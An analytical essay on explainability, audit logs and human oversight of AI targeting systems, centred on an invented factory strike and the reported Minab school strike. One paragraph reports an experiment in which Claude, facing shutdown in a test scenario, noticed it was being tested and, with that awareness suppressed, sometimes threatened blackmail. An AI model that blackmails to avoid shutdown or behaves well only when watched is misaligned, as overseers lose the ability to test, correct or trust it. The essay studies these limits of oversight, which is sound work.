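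An auditor with access to a model's weights could use the lens to look for words such as "factory" or "outdated" when the model recommended the building. Finding one would be a good reason to investigate further. The absence of such words would prove little, because the basic form of the lens detects only concepts that fit into a single unit of the model's vocabulary, so it could miss "military compound". The patterns it detects also make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the most active ones, Claude could no longer do much multi-step reasoning, but it still answered multiple-choice questions and picked facts out of a text about as well as before. The lens might therefore detect little of the routine work a model does, such as sorting buildings into categories. Neel Nanda, who leads a similar research team at Google DeepMind, has replicated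 some of the findings on a model from outside Anthropic, but Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete.

### Whether armed forces need explanations

All these methods take effort and can mislead, so whether armed forces should use them is open to question. Nathan Wood argued in 2024 that engineers need explanations more than soldiers do. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that explainability should have priority in targeting. According to Lawfare, he is also the main technology adviser for a manual on how international law applies to AI in warfare.

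Sullivan argues from the law's three main rules. He thinks AI can help most with distinction, because software may tell military targets from civilian ones more accurately than people do. Civilians who may be taking part in the fighting are a harder case. A US Navy handbook requires combatants to make "an honest determination" about such people from the relevant facts available at the time, and a commander can hardly do that without knowing which facts the software relied on.

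Proportionality is harder for software because the military advantage of an attack changes as the war does. Germany holds that this advantage cannot be calculated in the abstract. Sullivan says that if software weighs that advantage against civilian harm, the commander may not know how much each counted, and he loses control of a judgement that the law expects him to make. Precautions are also a problem, because it is difficult to verify a target without knowing what information led to its nomination.

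Sullivan also complains that governments have lost interest in explainability. In a 2023 declaration led by the United States, states committed to transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation for military AI, but not to explainability. He predicts that the rush to adopt systems nobody understands will "inexorably lead to catastrophe". His legal argument shows only that commanders would struggle to do their duty, which falls well short of showing that catastrophe is certain.

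Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares a soldier who works with opaque AI to a dog handler. The handler can't see into the dog's mind, but he has trained with it and can sense when it is likely to misbehave. Wood argues that soldiers can similarly trust a system because it has done well in tests under many conditions and because they know it from long use. An explanation may be as hard to follow as the system itself, and it won't help soldiers who don't trust it. Wood adds that a wrong explanation may do more damage than none, since without an explanation it is at least clear that the human has to judge for himself. He isn't against explainable AI and accepts that well-designed tools could reduce some of the risks.

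The clothing factory is awkward for both of them. Sullivan is right that the officer needed to know about the label, but he could have learned of it from a line on the screen giving the source and date of the database entry, without any account of how the program worked. Much of what Sullivan asks for is evidence about the target, not an explanation of the software. His case is strongest on proportionality, because a commander cannot learn how a program weighed a building's value against the lives inside by looking at the building again. Even there, an army could avoid the problem by not letting the software make that judgement.

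Wood's tests would have missed the fault unless the testers had thought to include outdated labels. The program might have passed every test that used current labels. Familiarity with the program might have made things worse by encouraging automation bias.

Language models cause a further problem for Wood, because they may recognise when they are being tested. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the ranking of unspoken words before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to such words, it sometimes threatened blackmail. The scenario was contrived, and it doesn't follow that a vision model would behave differently in a test. But a language model may do well in a test partly because it is being tested.

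*Algorithmic fog of war* takes a position between Wood's and Sullivan's. It argues that states should balance performance against transparency, and that fully opaque AI, meaning AI with no degree of interpretability, is inconsistent with the law of armed conflict. The article mainly concerns physical weapons such as robots, not decision-support software. It is also unclear which systems count as fully opaque. Anyone with a working copy of a neural network and its inputs can run a counterfactual test on it, even without understanding its calculations. If that is enough to make a system interpretable, the rule would prohibit almost no systems.

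### What each reader needs

Wood writes mainly about soldiers and Sullivan about commanders, and both groups need an explanation before the strike. An operator with a minute to spare needs a warning that might change his decision, such as "This nomination depends on a database entry from 2014 that nobody has confirmed since," rather than a table of Shapley values. Such warnings have to be rare, because he will soon click past one that appears on every nomination. He also needs to know in advance where the program tends to fail.

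An auditor has weeks and can examine more than one strike. She needs the text that the operator saw, the method that produced it, and a working copy of the program to repeat the tests. She could then delete the label from all 1,000 nominations and rerun the program on each. If 140 of them fell below 0.70, she would have a list of buildings, some perhaps still standing, that became targets because of a database entry, and she could check how old each entry was. If she receives a surrogate model, she needs the list of cases it gets wrong as well as the percentage.

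A legislator is unlikely to run any tests and needs different information. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), the overseers of American civil agencies need to know the reasons, evidence and trade-offs behind a decision, and which official or institution was responsible for it. Feature attribution can help with the reasons, but it can't identify the office that should have updated the database, or the general who knew the entries were old and used the program anyway. A committee also needs to know how many other nominations had the same fault and what the army has done about it.

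Giving legislators more technical detail could weaken their oversight. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who admitted during a Supreme Court case about air pollution, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Committee members who receive 40 pages of attribution values may well defer to the army for the same reason.

A short explanation is better for committee members, but it must also be faithful, meaning that it describes how the program actually produces its output. Suppose the army told the committee that its program "nominates walled buildings with at least two lorries", and added truthfully that this rule matched 95% of past nominations. The members might demand a minimum of four lorries. The army could agree and announce a reform without correcting any of the outdated database labels that actually led to the nominations.

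## What a record of a decision can show

A decision record holds the inputs, outputs, settings, human actions and times that belong to one decision. If the army had kept a good record, including what went into the program, an investigator could have worked backwards from the crater to the coordinates, then to the approval, the nomination and the clothing factory's outdated label. She would not have needed to know how the program worked or what the weights inside the model do.

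Banks and hospitals have a similar problem. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Reviewers want to know which version of the model was running, with what settings, and who approved it, but they have to search through software logs, configuration files and emails. Ojewale and colleagues propose a single chronological log that records human approvals and waivers alongside technical events. Each approval names the person responsible, the reason, what it covers and any conditions.

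### The fields of a sufficient record

A targeting record needs some fields that a bank's log doesn't. Here is an invented record for the factory, supposing that an officer approved the strike:

| Field | Entry for the clothing factory |
|---|---|
| Stated purpose | "Nominates military buildings in this district for review by a named officer", version of 3 March |
| Data sources and their dates | Satellite image, two days old; database label "military compound", 2014 |
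| Model version and settings | Version 4.2; nominates buildings that score above 0.70 |
| Output and confidence | Nominated, with a score of 0.90 |
| Alternatives shown | Strike now, strike at night; "keep watching" visible but not selectable |
| Who saw what, and for how long | Officer had the nomination open for 3 minutes and the image for 12 seconds; never opened the database entry |
| Legal advice | Adviser cleared a strike on "a military compound" |
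| Changes | Staff moved the strike from night to morning |
| Approval | Officer's name, time, and the order that gave him the authority |
| Later assessment | Building destroyed; sewing machines in the rubble |

Every record should state the purpose of the AI system, because that purpose can change. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, note that operators turned Maven from video analysis to targeting by experimenting with it. They call this "intention creep" and argue that such a change should trigger a new legal review. If each record names the version of the purpose then in force, an inspector can find when the use went beyond it. Assaad and Dorsey also want auditability at every stage from target development to the assessment after the strike, which requires records that begin before the approval.

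A score of 0.90 in the confidence field means a 90% chance that the building is military only if about 90% of buildings with that score have turned out to be military. The record should therefore show whether anyone has checked this and, if so, what they found. Checking requires the later assessment, because the army can't count its mistakes without it.

How much an approval can reveal depends on the options the person had. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervising a simulated AI system saw six possible actions but could sometimes select only four, two or one of them, because the AI had ruled out the rest as unsafe. Narrowing the options may prevent mistakes, but it may also take away the person's responsibility, which was the reason for involving a human. If the officer in the factory example could only choose when to strike, his approval does not show whether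 he would have preferred to wait.

A record of legal advice needs to include the question the adviser was asked as well as the answer. The adviser in the example judged the label rather than the building, and a record containing only "legal: cleared" would not show this.

An investigator may need more than one system to fill in these fields. The label can be in one database and the correction in another that isn't connected to it, a problem that also came up in the targeting of Iran. The investigator needs both databases as they were on the day of the strike, since today's version may already include the correction.

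### Making alterations visible

After a bad strike, someone may want to change the record. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) call for the European Union to ban targeting systems whose actions nobody can reconstruct afterwards, and to make "tamper-proof" logs the minimum condition for lawful use. That standard is unrealistic, because whoever runs a computer can usually change what is on it. A more achievable aim is to make changes to the log easy to detect, usually with a hash chain.

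A hash function is a calculation that turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same digest. In a hash chain, the computer works out the digest of each entry from the text of the entry and the digest of the one before it:

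d(n) = H(entry n, d(n−1))

H is the hash function and d(n) is the digest of entry *n*. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses an agreed starting value. Here is part of an invented log, with digests cut to four characters (those in the software by Ojewale and colleagues have 64).

| Entry | Previous digest | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 Officer opens nomination | start | 7c1e |
| 14:02 Officer closes it without opening the database entry | 7c1e | a90b |
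| 14:03 Officer approves strike | a90b | 35f2 |

If somebody later edits the second line to read "after opening the database entry", an auditor who recalculates the chain gets d417 for that line instead of a90b, so she knows that something has changed. If the forger also replaces a90b with d417, the third line's digest no longer matches, because it was calculated using a90b. To hide the edit, he would have to recalculate the digest of every later entry.

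A computer can recalculate a chain of digests in seconds, so somebody who controls the whole log can rewrite it from any point onwards and produce a chain with no mismatch. He can also delete the last 50 entries, which leaves a shorter chain that still has no mismatch. The method works only if someone he doesn't control already holds a digest. Ojewale and colleagues suggest lodging digests with an outside timestamping service, and an army could send its latest one to the inspector general every hour. The digest would reveal nothing about any target, but if anyone later altered an earlier entry, the recalculated chain would no longer produce the digest that she holds. A forger would have at most an hour to alter a new entry before the next digest went out.

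A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. If an analyst types "label confirmed today" without checking, the chain preserves the lie like any other entry. The chain also can't detect events that nobody logged. If a colonel telephones the officer and tells him to clear the target, the call leaves no gap in the chain because it was never entered.

An investigator can find some of these omissions by comparing the log with records that other people keep. If a launcher's counter shows 31 missiles fired and the log contains 30 approvals, either the log is missing an approval or somebody fired without one. Telephone records might show that the colonel called, though probably not what he said.

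Even a complete and accurate log gives only the order of events. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail can't show that one event caused another. An officer who opens an image and then approves a strike may have made up his mind before he looked.

### Two officers and 240 nominations

Suppose an intact log shows that two officers approved 240 nominations in an eight-hour shift. If they divided the list and never took a break, they had an average of four minutes for each nomination. If the rules required both officers to review every nomination, each officer had an average of two minutes for each.

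Some reported decision times are shorter than four minutes. Küsters and Conradie quote a Guardian report that the goal for Maven in 2024 was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds for each person, which implies about 20 people. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) uses the 20-second approvals reported in Gaza to illustrate a human who is present but isn't really overseeing anything. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they say that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. If they are right, an investigator would learn more from the confidence settings than from how long officers took to decide.

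Whether four minutes is enough depends on what the officers had to do. Suppose their orders require them to look at the image (one minute), check the no-strike list (one minute), check the age of the database entry (one minute) and read the casualty estimate (two minutes). These steps take five minutes, so the officers could complete them for at most 192 nominations in 960 minutes. At least 48 approvals went without the full check, unless somebody else had done part of it beforehand. An investigator can establish this without interviewing either officer.

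If a record shows that an approval took three minutes, a reviewer can tell that the officers had time for the review steps, but not that they did them. The time a nomination was open is the longest an officer could have spent on it, and he may have spent most of that time on something else. A very fast approval can also be careful, if the officer had been studying the same compound all week.

The average also doesn't show differences between nominations. The officers might have approved 200 of them in 30 seconds each, which would leave more than 21 minutes for each of the other 40. That could be a sensible way to work if the 200 were tanks in an open desert. An investigator needs to know which group the clothing factory was in, so the log must include the times for each nomination, not just the totals for the shift.

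The number of rejections would also be revealing. Suppose earlier assessments found that 5% of the program's nominations were wrong, so a list of 240 should contain about 12 mistakes. If the officers approved the entire list, they almost certainly missed some, either because they didn't check or because nothing on their screens would have exposed the mistakes, in which case telling them to be more careful wouldn't help.

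The four-minute figure is better evidence about whoever drew up the roster than about the two officers, because that person knew roughly how many nominations the program produced and assigned two people to review them. Küsters and Conradie propose a minimum review period before anyone can act on a recommendation. It would be easy to verify from a log that an army kept to this period, but not that officers used the time to check the recommendation. Küsters and Conradie also warn against rewarding people for the number of targets they deliver, since this discourages the checking that the extra time is for.

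### Whether an approval shows that a person decided

An approval shows that someone using the officer's account accepted a recommendation at a certain time. If people nearly always accept what software recommends, the approval shows little else.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight pictures, each for about two-thirds of a second and each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times. The robot said that it could be wrong, but participants did not know that its opinions were random.

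When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people, and 67.3% of the time in an online experiment with 423. In those rounds, their accuracy dropped from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. A machine that didn't look human and displayed its opinion in a text box still changed people's minds 65.1% of the time.

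Laboratory participants who gave in to the robot were no more confident in the answer they switched to (about 48 out of 100) than in their first answer (about 49). So an officer may approve a nomination without believing it is correct.

Kahn and colleagues found much less deference among 236 cadets at West Point. The cadets had 10 or 7 seconds to tell whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that they were told came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which had given the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries.

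In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. These figures understate the problem because the advice was correct in many of those rounds. When Kahn and colleagues counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for factors such as age and knowledge of AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Training may explain the difference, but the experiment couldn't show that. Cadets also did much better than civilians in the practice rounds, although practice scores didn't predict who would follow wrong advice.

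The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure appears to include everyone who kept their first answer, even if it already matched the advice. Five easy rounds for each of 236 cadets, with AI advice in four of nine experimental conditions, would give about 524 rounds, close to the 516 the paper counts. So the 45% isn't good evidence that people distrust software.

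Officers sometimes reject correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it. An officer who often rejects recommendations therefore does not necessarily have better judgement than one who seldom does.

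The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but one difference matters for records. The cadets had a guide to the aircraft and could check the answer in the easier rounds. Holbrook's participants couldn't look at the symbol again, so they had only their memory and the robot to rely on. An officer who sees just a label and a score is in much the same position. Knowing whether an officer had the original image in front of him may therefore be more useful than knowing that he pressed the button.

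Neither experiment resembles a headquarters at war. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task "bears no resemblance" to real military procedures. The cadets were students who volunteered in return for a little course credit, and they judged ten aircraft rather than 120 nominations in a shift. Kahn and colleagues tested only whether people follow wrong advice, not whether they overlook things the software leaves out.

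People can even follow software to a choice that almost nobody would otherwise make. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes a security task in which participants looked at scanning results and said which of several people was the terrorist. Essentially nobody picked person C without AI advice, but 35% did when told that an AI had identified C. Several explained their choice by saying that AI doesn't make mistakes.

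Researchers could measure this influence because they knew what people thought without the software's advice. An army's log usually lacks this information, because the officer first learns of the building from the nomination. For one nomination in 20, or 12 of the 240, the army could first show the officer the image without the label or score and ask what he thinks the building is. If officers later dropped their own answer in two-thirds of the cases where the software disagreed, an investigator would know to give little weight to their approvals. The sample should include some buildings that the software rejected, or the officer would know that everything on his screen was a suspected target.

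This might also improve the decisions. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only if they ask. They cite a study in which such measures reduced overtrust, but its participants were planning healthy meals, not making military decisions.

### Objections to keeping records

Officers who know that an auditor will read the record may write it to satisfy the auditor. If the form has a box for reasons, all 240 approvals may contain the sentence "target verified, expected harm not excessive". This is a good argument for relying less on typed reasons and more on traces that officers leave as they work, such as which files they opened. But officers can learn to leave those traces too, by opening each image for ten seconds before they approve. An auditor could then ask a few officers to describe what they saw in the images, soon after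 a shift and before anyone knows how the strikes turned out. Officers who had opened the images without studying them would struggle to describe them.

Worse, people may stop writing down their doubts. An analyst who suspects that a label is out of date may phone instead of sending a message that could later end a colleague's career. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs shouldn't become an excuse for surveillance of the people who work with them. Küsters and Conradie propose that EU states report targeting errors under a system modelled on aviation safety reporting, which largely protects people who report honest mistakes. Such protection should make people more willing to record their doubts, though it would be hard to extend to an officer suspected of a war crime.

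Records also create a security risk. An enemy who obtained a complete log of 240 nominations would learn what the army had noticed and what it had missed. Most of this information already exists in target folders and databases, so the added danger comes mainly from collecting it in one place. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the shared log hold only digests and redacted summaries that point to fuller, more tightly controlled records, and that every inspection of the evidence also be logged.

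An enemy who stole the digest of a target's coordinates could identify the target by calculating the digest for every building in the town and looking for a match, since a town has few enough buildings to check them all. The army can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before calculating its digest, and storing the number with the full record. A government could use the same technique to seal a record now and let foreign inspectors confirm later that nobody had changed it.

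Combat also destroys records. A drone crashes with its memory on board, a shell hits the truck that holds the server, or jamming cuts the link before anyone can copy the data. This is a serious problem for weapons at the front, but much less so for planned strikes, because the nomination, legal advice and approval normally happen at a headquarters. A drone whose link is too weak for video might still be able to send a short entry with the time, its position and the software version.

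Lost records also complicate a hash chain, because an auditor can't tell from the chain alone whether fire destroyed a missing entry or somebody deleted it. If each vehicle keeps its own chain and sends out digests when it can, a loss affects only the entries since its last copy, and the unit can log when and how the loss happened. An overseer shouldn't treat one missing record as a sign of guilt. But if a force loses 5% of its records overall and 60% of those for strikes that killed civilians, the overseer should find out whether the fighting was heavier in those places and who had access to the server afterwards.

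## The Minab school strike as a test

The clothing factory example has a real counterpart in the school strike in Minab, a city of about 80,000 people in southern Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles wrecked a primary school there that American intelligence still classified as a military facility. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. By 27 November, when ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reported from the ruins, the Pentagon had published no findings and the United States had not accepted responsibility.

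Most public knowledge of the American side therefore comes from people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Its September investigation, which also appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), draws on officials directly involved in the Pentagon inquiry. These officials were limited in what they could share, and they may prefer some explanations to others. But their account is detailed, and commercial satellite images support part of it.

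### How the school became a target

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. A satellite analysis by Amnesty International, cited by Military Times, found that a wall between the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg's analysis found that the walls and separate entrances were completed in 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had its own website. The remaining naval base was less than 100 yards away.

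In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and logged remarks about them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting, and the old classification stayed in place. It isn't clear how much the analyst had understood. Officials cited by Bloomberg mention remarks about modifications, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a note identifying a school. Such a note should have been enough to correct the classification, while a remark about a new wall, for example, would have been a reason to look again.

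In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, according to The New Indian Express, so staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets in a matter of days. Planners gave the IRGC's navy high priority. Somebody entered the Minab site in the Maven Smart System under its old classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. With Maven, staff spent several minutes on target-list work that had taken hours in earlier wars.

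People then reviewed the site at several stages. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally take part in such reviews, and the officials said that confidence in the military classification remained high throughout. Some personnel at Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials could not explain why they expected this. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

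This is an odd kind of automation bias. In the experiments with pictures and aircraft, people accepted a machine's output. At Central Command, some people apparently assumed the data was sound because the software gave no warning, though nobody had established that the software checked for that problem.

The Pentagon staff responsible for limiting civilian harm never reviewed the site. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten members to one. The officials blamed both these cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning. The team's review wasn't mandatory, though it had become routine.

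A review might not have saved the school. Even the old team of ten would have had only days to check 1,000 targets, or 100 each. But the team's work included mapping the civilian surroundings of targets, and a school with a website is relatively easy to find.

### The strike and the dead

According to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), American officials said the air strikes began at 9:45 a.m. local time, and the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later. Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds. The Associated Press, in a reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), reports only "at least one" American missile.

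The number of dead varies by source:

- ABC Color gives 156: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic.
- The prosecutor in Minab also gave 156 in April, including 120 pupils, as reported by DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. He counted the unborn child of a pregnant teacher separately.
- The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran put the toll at 156 or more, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026).
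- Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.
- Iranian state media put it at 168, including 123 children, in a report relayed by Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a Russian state outlet.
- The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), from a Dutch legal research centre, gave at least 175 in March.

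The US government has confirmed none of these figures. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted an Iranian-American journalist, Banafsheh Zand, who said that only sources within the Iranian regime had confirmed the deaths, and asked what boys were doing in a girls' school. Later counts show that the school taught both boys and girls. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* says the research group has since published the victims' names and ages, so others can check the count without relying on a government's total.

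### What overseers learned, and when

Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. President Trump publicly suggested that Iran had done it. By early March, a preliminary internal review had found that American forces were likely responsible, and newspapers soon reported this. People briefed on the review said Central Command had built the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relayed reporting by The New York Times.

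Democrats in Congress asked about AI almost at once. Forty-six senators wrote to the Pentagon, and more than 120 House members followed on 12 March. The House members asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and if so, whether a human had verified the target's accuracy.

The Pentagon could have answered these sensible questions truthfully and revealed very little. It could have replied that AI had not identified the school, because the classification came from a database that people maintained, and that several people had reviewed the target. Both statements would fit Bloomberg's later account, but the lawmakers would not have learned from them that some reviewers were counting on the software to detect old data. A better question would have been which checks each person believed somebody or something else had already done.

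On 13 March Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would lead an investigation, and promised to share the truth once the Pentagon had it. In testimony to the House in May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, linked the impact to an American attack. Bloomberg reported the analyst's 2019 remarks in June. The same month, Trump said nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and cited an investigation the public hadn't seen.

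By 19 June the inquiry was in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Days later, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, although investigators had already interviewed service members involved in the strike.

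The two most informative accounts came in September, when the UN mission announced its findings on the 17th and Bloomberg published its investigation a few days later. In October, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold back the Pentagon report until at least after the November elections, though the timing was not final, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials had described the investigation as all but complete for several months, while a Pentagon spokesman still called it ongoing. More than eight months after the March letters, lawmakers had no published answer.

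### Competing accounts of the cause

Four explanations are now in circulation:

- Former military officials told the news site Semafor in March that "humans — not AI" were to blame, because people had left stale data in the system.
- Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI contributed, along with outdated intelligence, compressed planning and the cuts to civilian-protection staff.
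- Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault.
- The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission described reliance on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, which American forces failed to verify adequately.

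The first three accounts disagree less than they seem to. People left the old classification in the database, other people relied on Maven to catch it, and Maven may have done everything the contract required. "Humans, not AI" fairly describes where the error began but doesn't explain well why it went uncorrected through so many reviews. Palantir's defence concerns what the company owed its customer, but an officer who misunderstood the software could cause the same deaths whatever the contract said.

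Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. These additions don't prove that the earlier version was defective, but they suggest that an automated check was technically possible, which matters under a rule that requires attackers to take feasible precautions. Some targeting experts have suggested a simpler check, comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps.

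It remains uncertain how much AI contributed to selecting the school. Military Times reports that Maven's language model, Claude, ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. If so, the Pentagon may have an AI-written legal justification for attacking the school. Military Times also cites Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. That comparison probably has little to do with Minab, where the error came from a database entry, not from misidentifying an object in an image. The New Indian Express concludes that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

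The UN mission's account is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's. In one, the building passed through the targeting process because of an old classification, while in the other, somebody had information that a particular person was there. Both could be true if a report about a commander moved an already listed site up the ranking. But anyone assessing such a report should have asked what the building was and who else was inside, so they would have had much less excuse for not checking.

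According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission also found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile that strayed from the naval base. Zand told Fox News that the school served the children of IRGC sailors and accused Iran of using civilians as shields. The mission found no evidence that the school was used for military purposes, and the children of sailors are civilians.

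According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, had "accomplished nothing for human rights". She also said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, a claim that didn't address the evidence about the school.

### What better evidence would have revealed

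The table shows when three kinds of evidence could have revealed each reported fact. "Wider access" means that an overseer outside Central Command could read its files and question its staff.

| Reported fact | Faithful explanation of Maven's output | Complete decision record | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classification was out of date | Before the strike, as a warning about an old entry | Within hours, by comparing the entry with recent images | After the strike, unless overseers saw the target list earlier |
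| An analyst had noticed changes in 2019 | Never, if Maven didn't have the remarks | Not from the record alone | As soon as somebody searched the other system |
| Intelligence placed a commander at the site | Before the strike, if Maven used it | Within hours | When overseers read the intelligence file |
| Staff had days to approve over 1,000 targets | Never | Within hours, from the approval times | During planning, if overseers could attend |
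| Some staff expected Maven to catch stale data | Only if it listed the checks it had not made | Partly, from files that reviewers left unopened | Through interviews |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Never | Within hours, from an empty field | Before the war, for the staff cuts |

A faithful explanation had the best chance of saving the children, because an officer could have read it before the launch. But it could have shown only that the entry was old, not that it was wrong, and the officer might have ignored that warning if hundreds of other targets had the same one.

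An explanation that faithfully reported the software's reasons wouldn't have been enough. Suppose Claude did draft a justification and wrote that the building was an IRGC naval facility. If that was why the software recommended striking it, the explanation would have been faithful but false about the building, and it would have confirmed the belief of a reviewer who was already confident.

An explanation of the software's output can't reveal the 2019 remarks, because they never entered the software and so couldn't have influenced the output. The usual remedy is to connect the two databases. If they aren't connected, an investigator has to know that the other database exists, and she couldn't learn that from a record listing only the sources that planners consulted.

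A complete record would have been most useful on the first day, when it could have shown whether the planners relied on the old entry, on intelligence about the senior commander, or on both. The public doesn't know how good the records were, but the inquiry apparently reconstructed much of what happened. Since then, outsiders have mainly lacked access, so AI's opacity can't explain most of their eight-month wait.

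A precise statement of Maven's purpose might have helped even before any strike, especially if it included what the software didn't do. Central Command staff believed that Maven was supposed to check for stale intelligence, and Palantir denies that it was. With a sentence such as "Maven ranks targets and doesn't check whether the intelligence about them is current," an inspector would have had a claim to test, and the reviewers would have known that the check was their job.

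Wider access would have been most useful before the war. A legislator who learned that Central Command had one civilian-harm specialist left could have asked who would do the work of the other nine, without needing to see any targets or understand any software. An outsider could also have found the school on a public map, but would not have known that it was on an American target list.

### Mistake or recklessness

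No public evidence suggests that anyone involved knew the building was a school and wanted to hit it. Trump's denial is weak evidence because he has an interest in the answer. The anonymous officials, however, describe people confidently relying on an incorrect entry, and even the UN mission, which is far more critical, based its finding on recklessness. The mission concluded that the missile was aimed at the building, which is compatible with an honest mistake about what the building was.

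Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, which separates the indifferent officer from the mistaken one. The mission concluded that the United States attacked while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. In press accounts, its reasons are mostly that American forces failed to update the intelligence or confirm that the building was a military objective. These failures are strong evidence that the precautions were inadequate but weaker evidence of awareness, because someone who is sure that he is looking at a naval facility may skip the same checks.

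The finding also attributes awareness to "the US", but a country's knowledge is spread across many people. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 may have had nothing to do with the war, and the officers who approved the target in 2026 may never have heard of the remarks. The government as a whole had the information, but perhaps no single person had both the information and the authority to stop the missile. That may be enough to hold a state responsible for poor precautions, but it isn't enough to convict anyone. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

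If anyone was reckless, it may have been someone who organised the campaign rather than someone who reviewed the school. As with Lavender's reported error rate, a commander who knew that some entries on a list of 1,000 targets were badly out of date, and left out the civilian-harm team anyway, could foresee that some strikes would hit places that were not military targets. But no public evidence shows how many such entries commanders thought there were.

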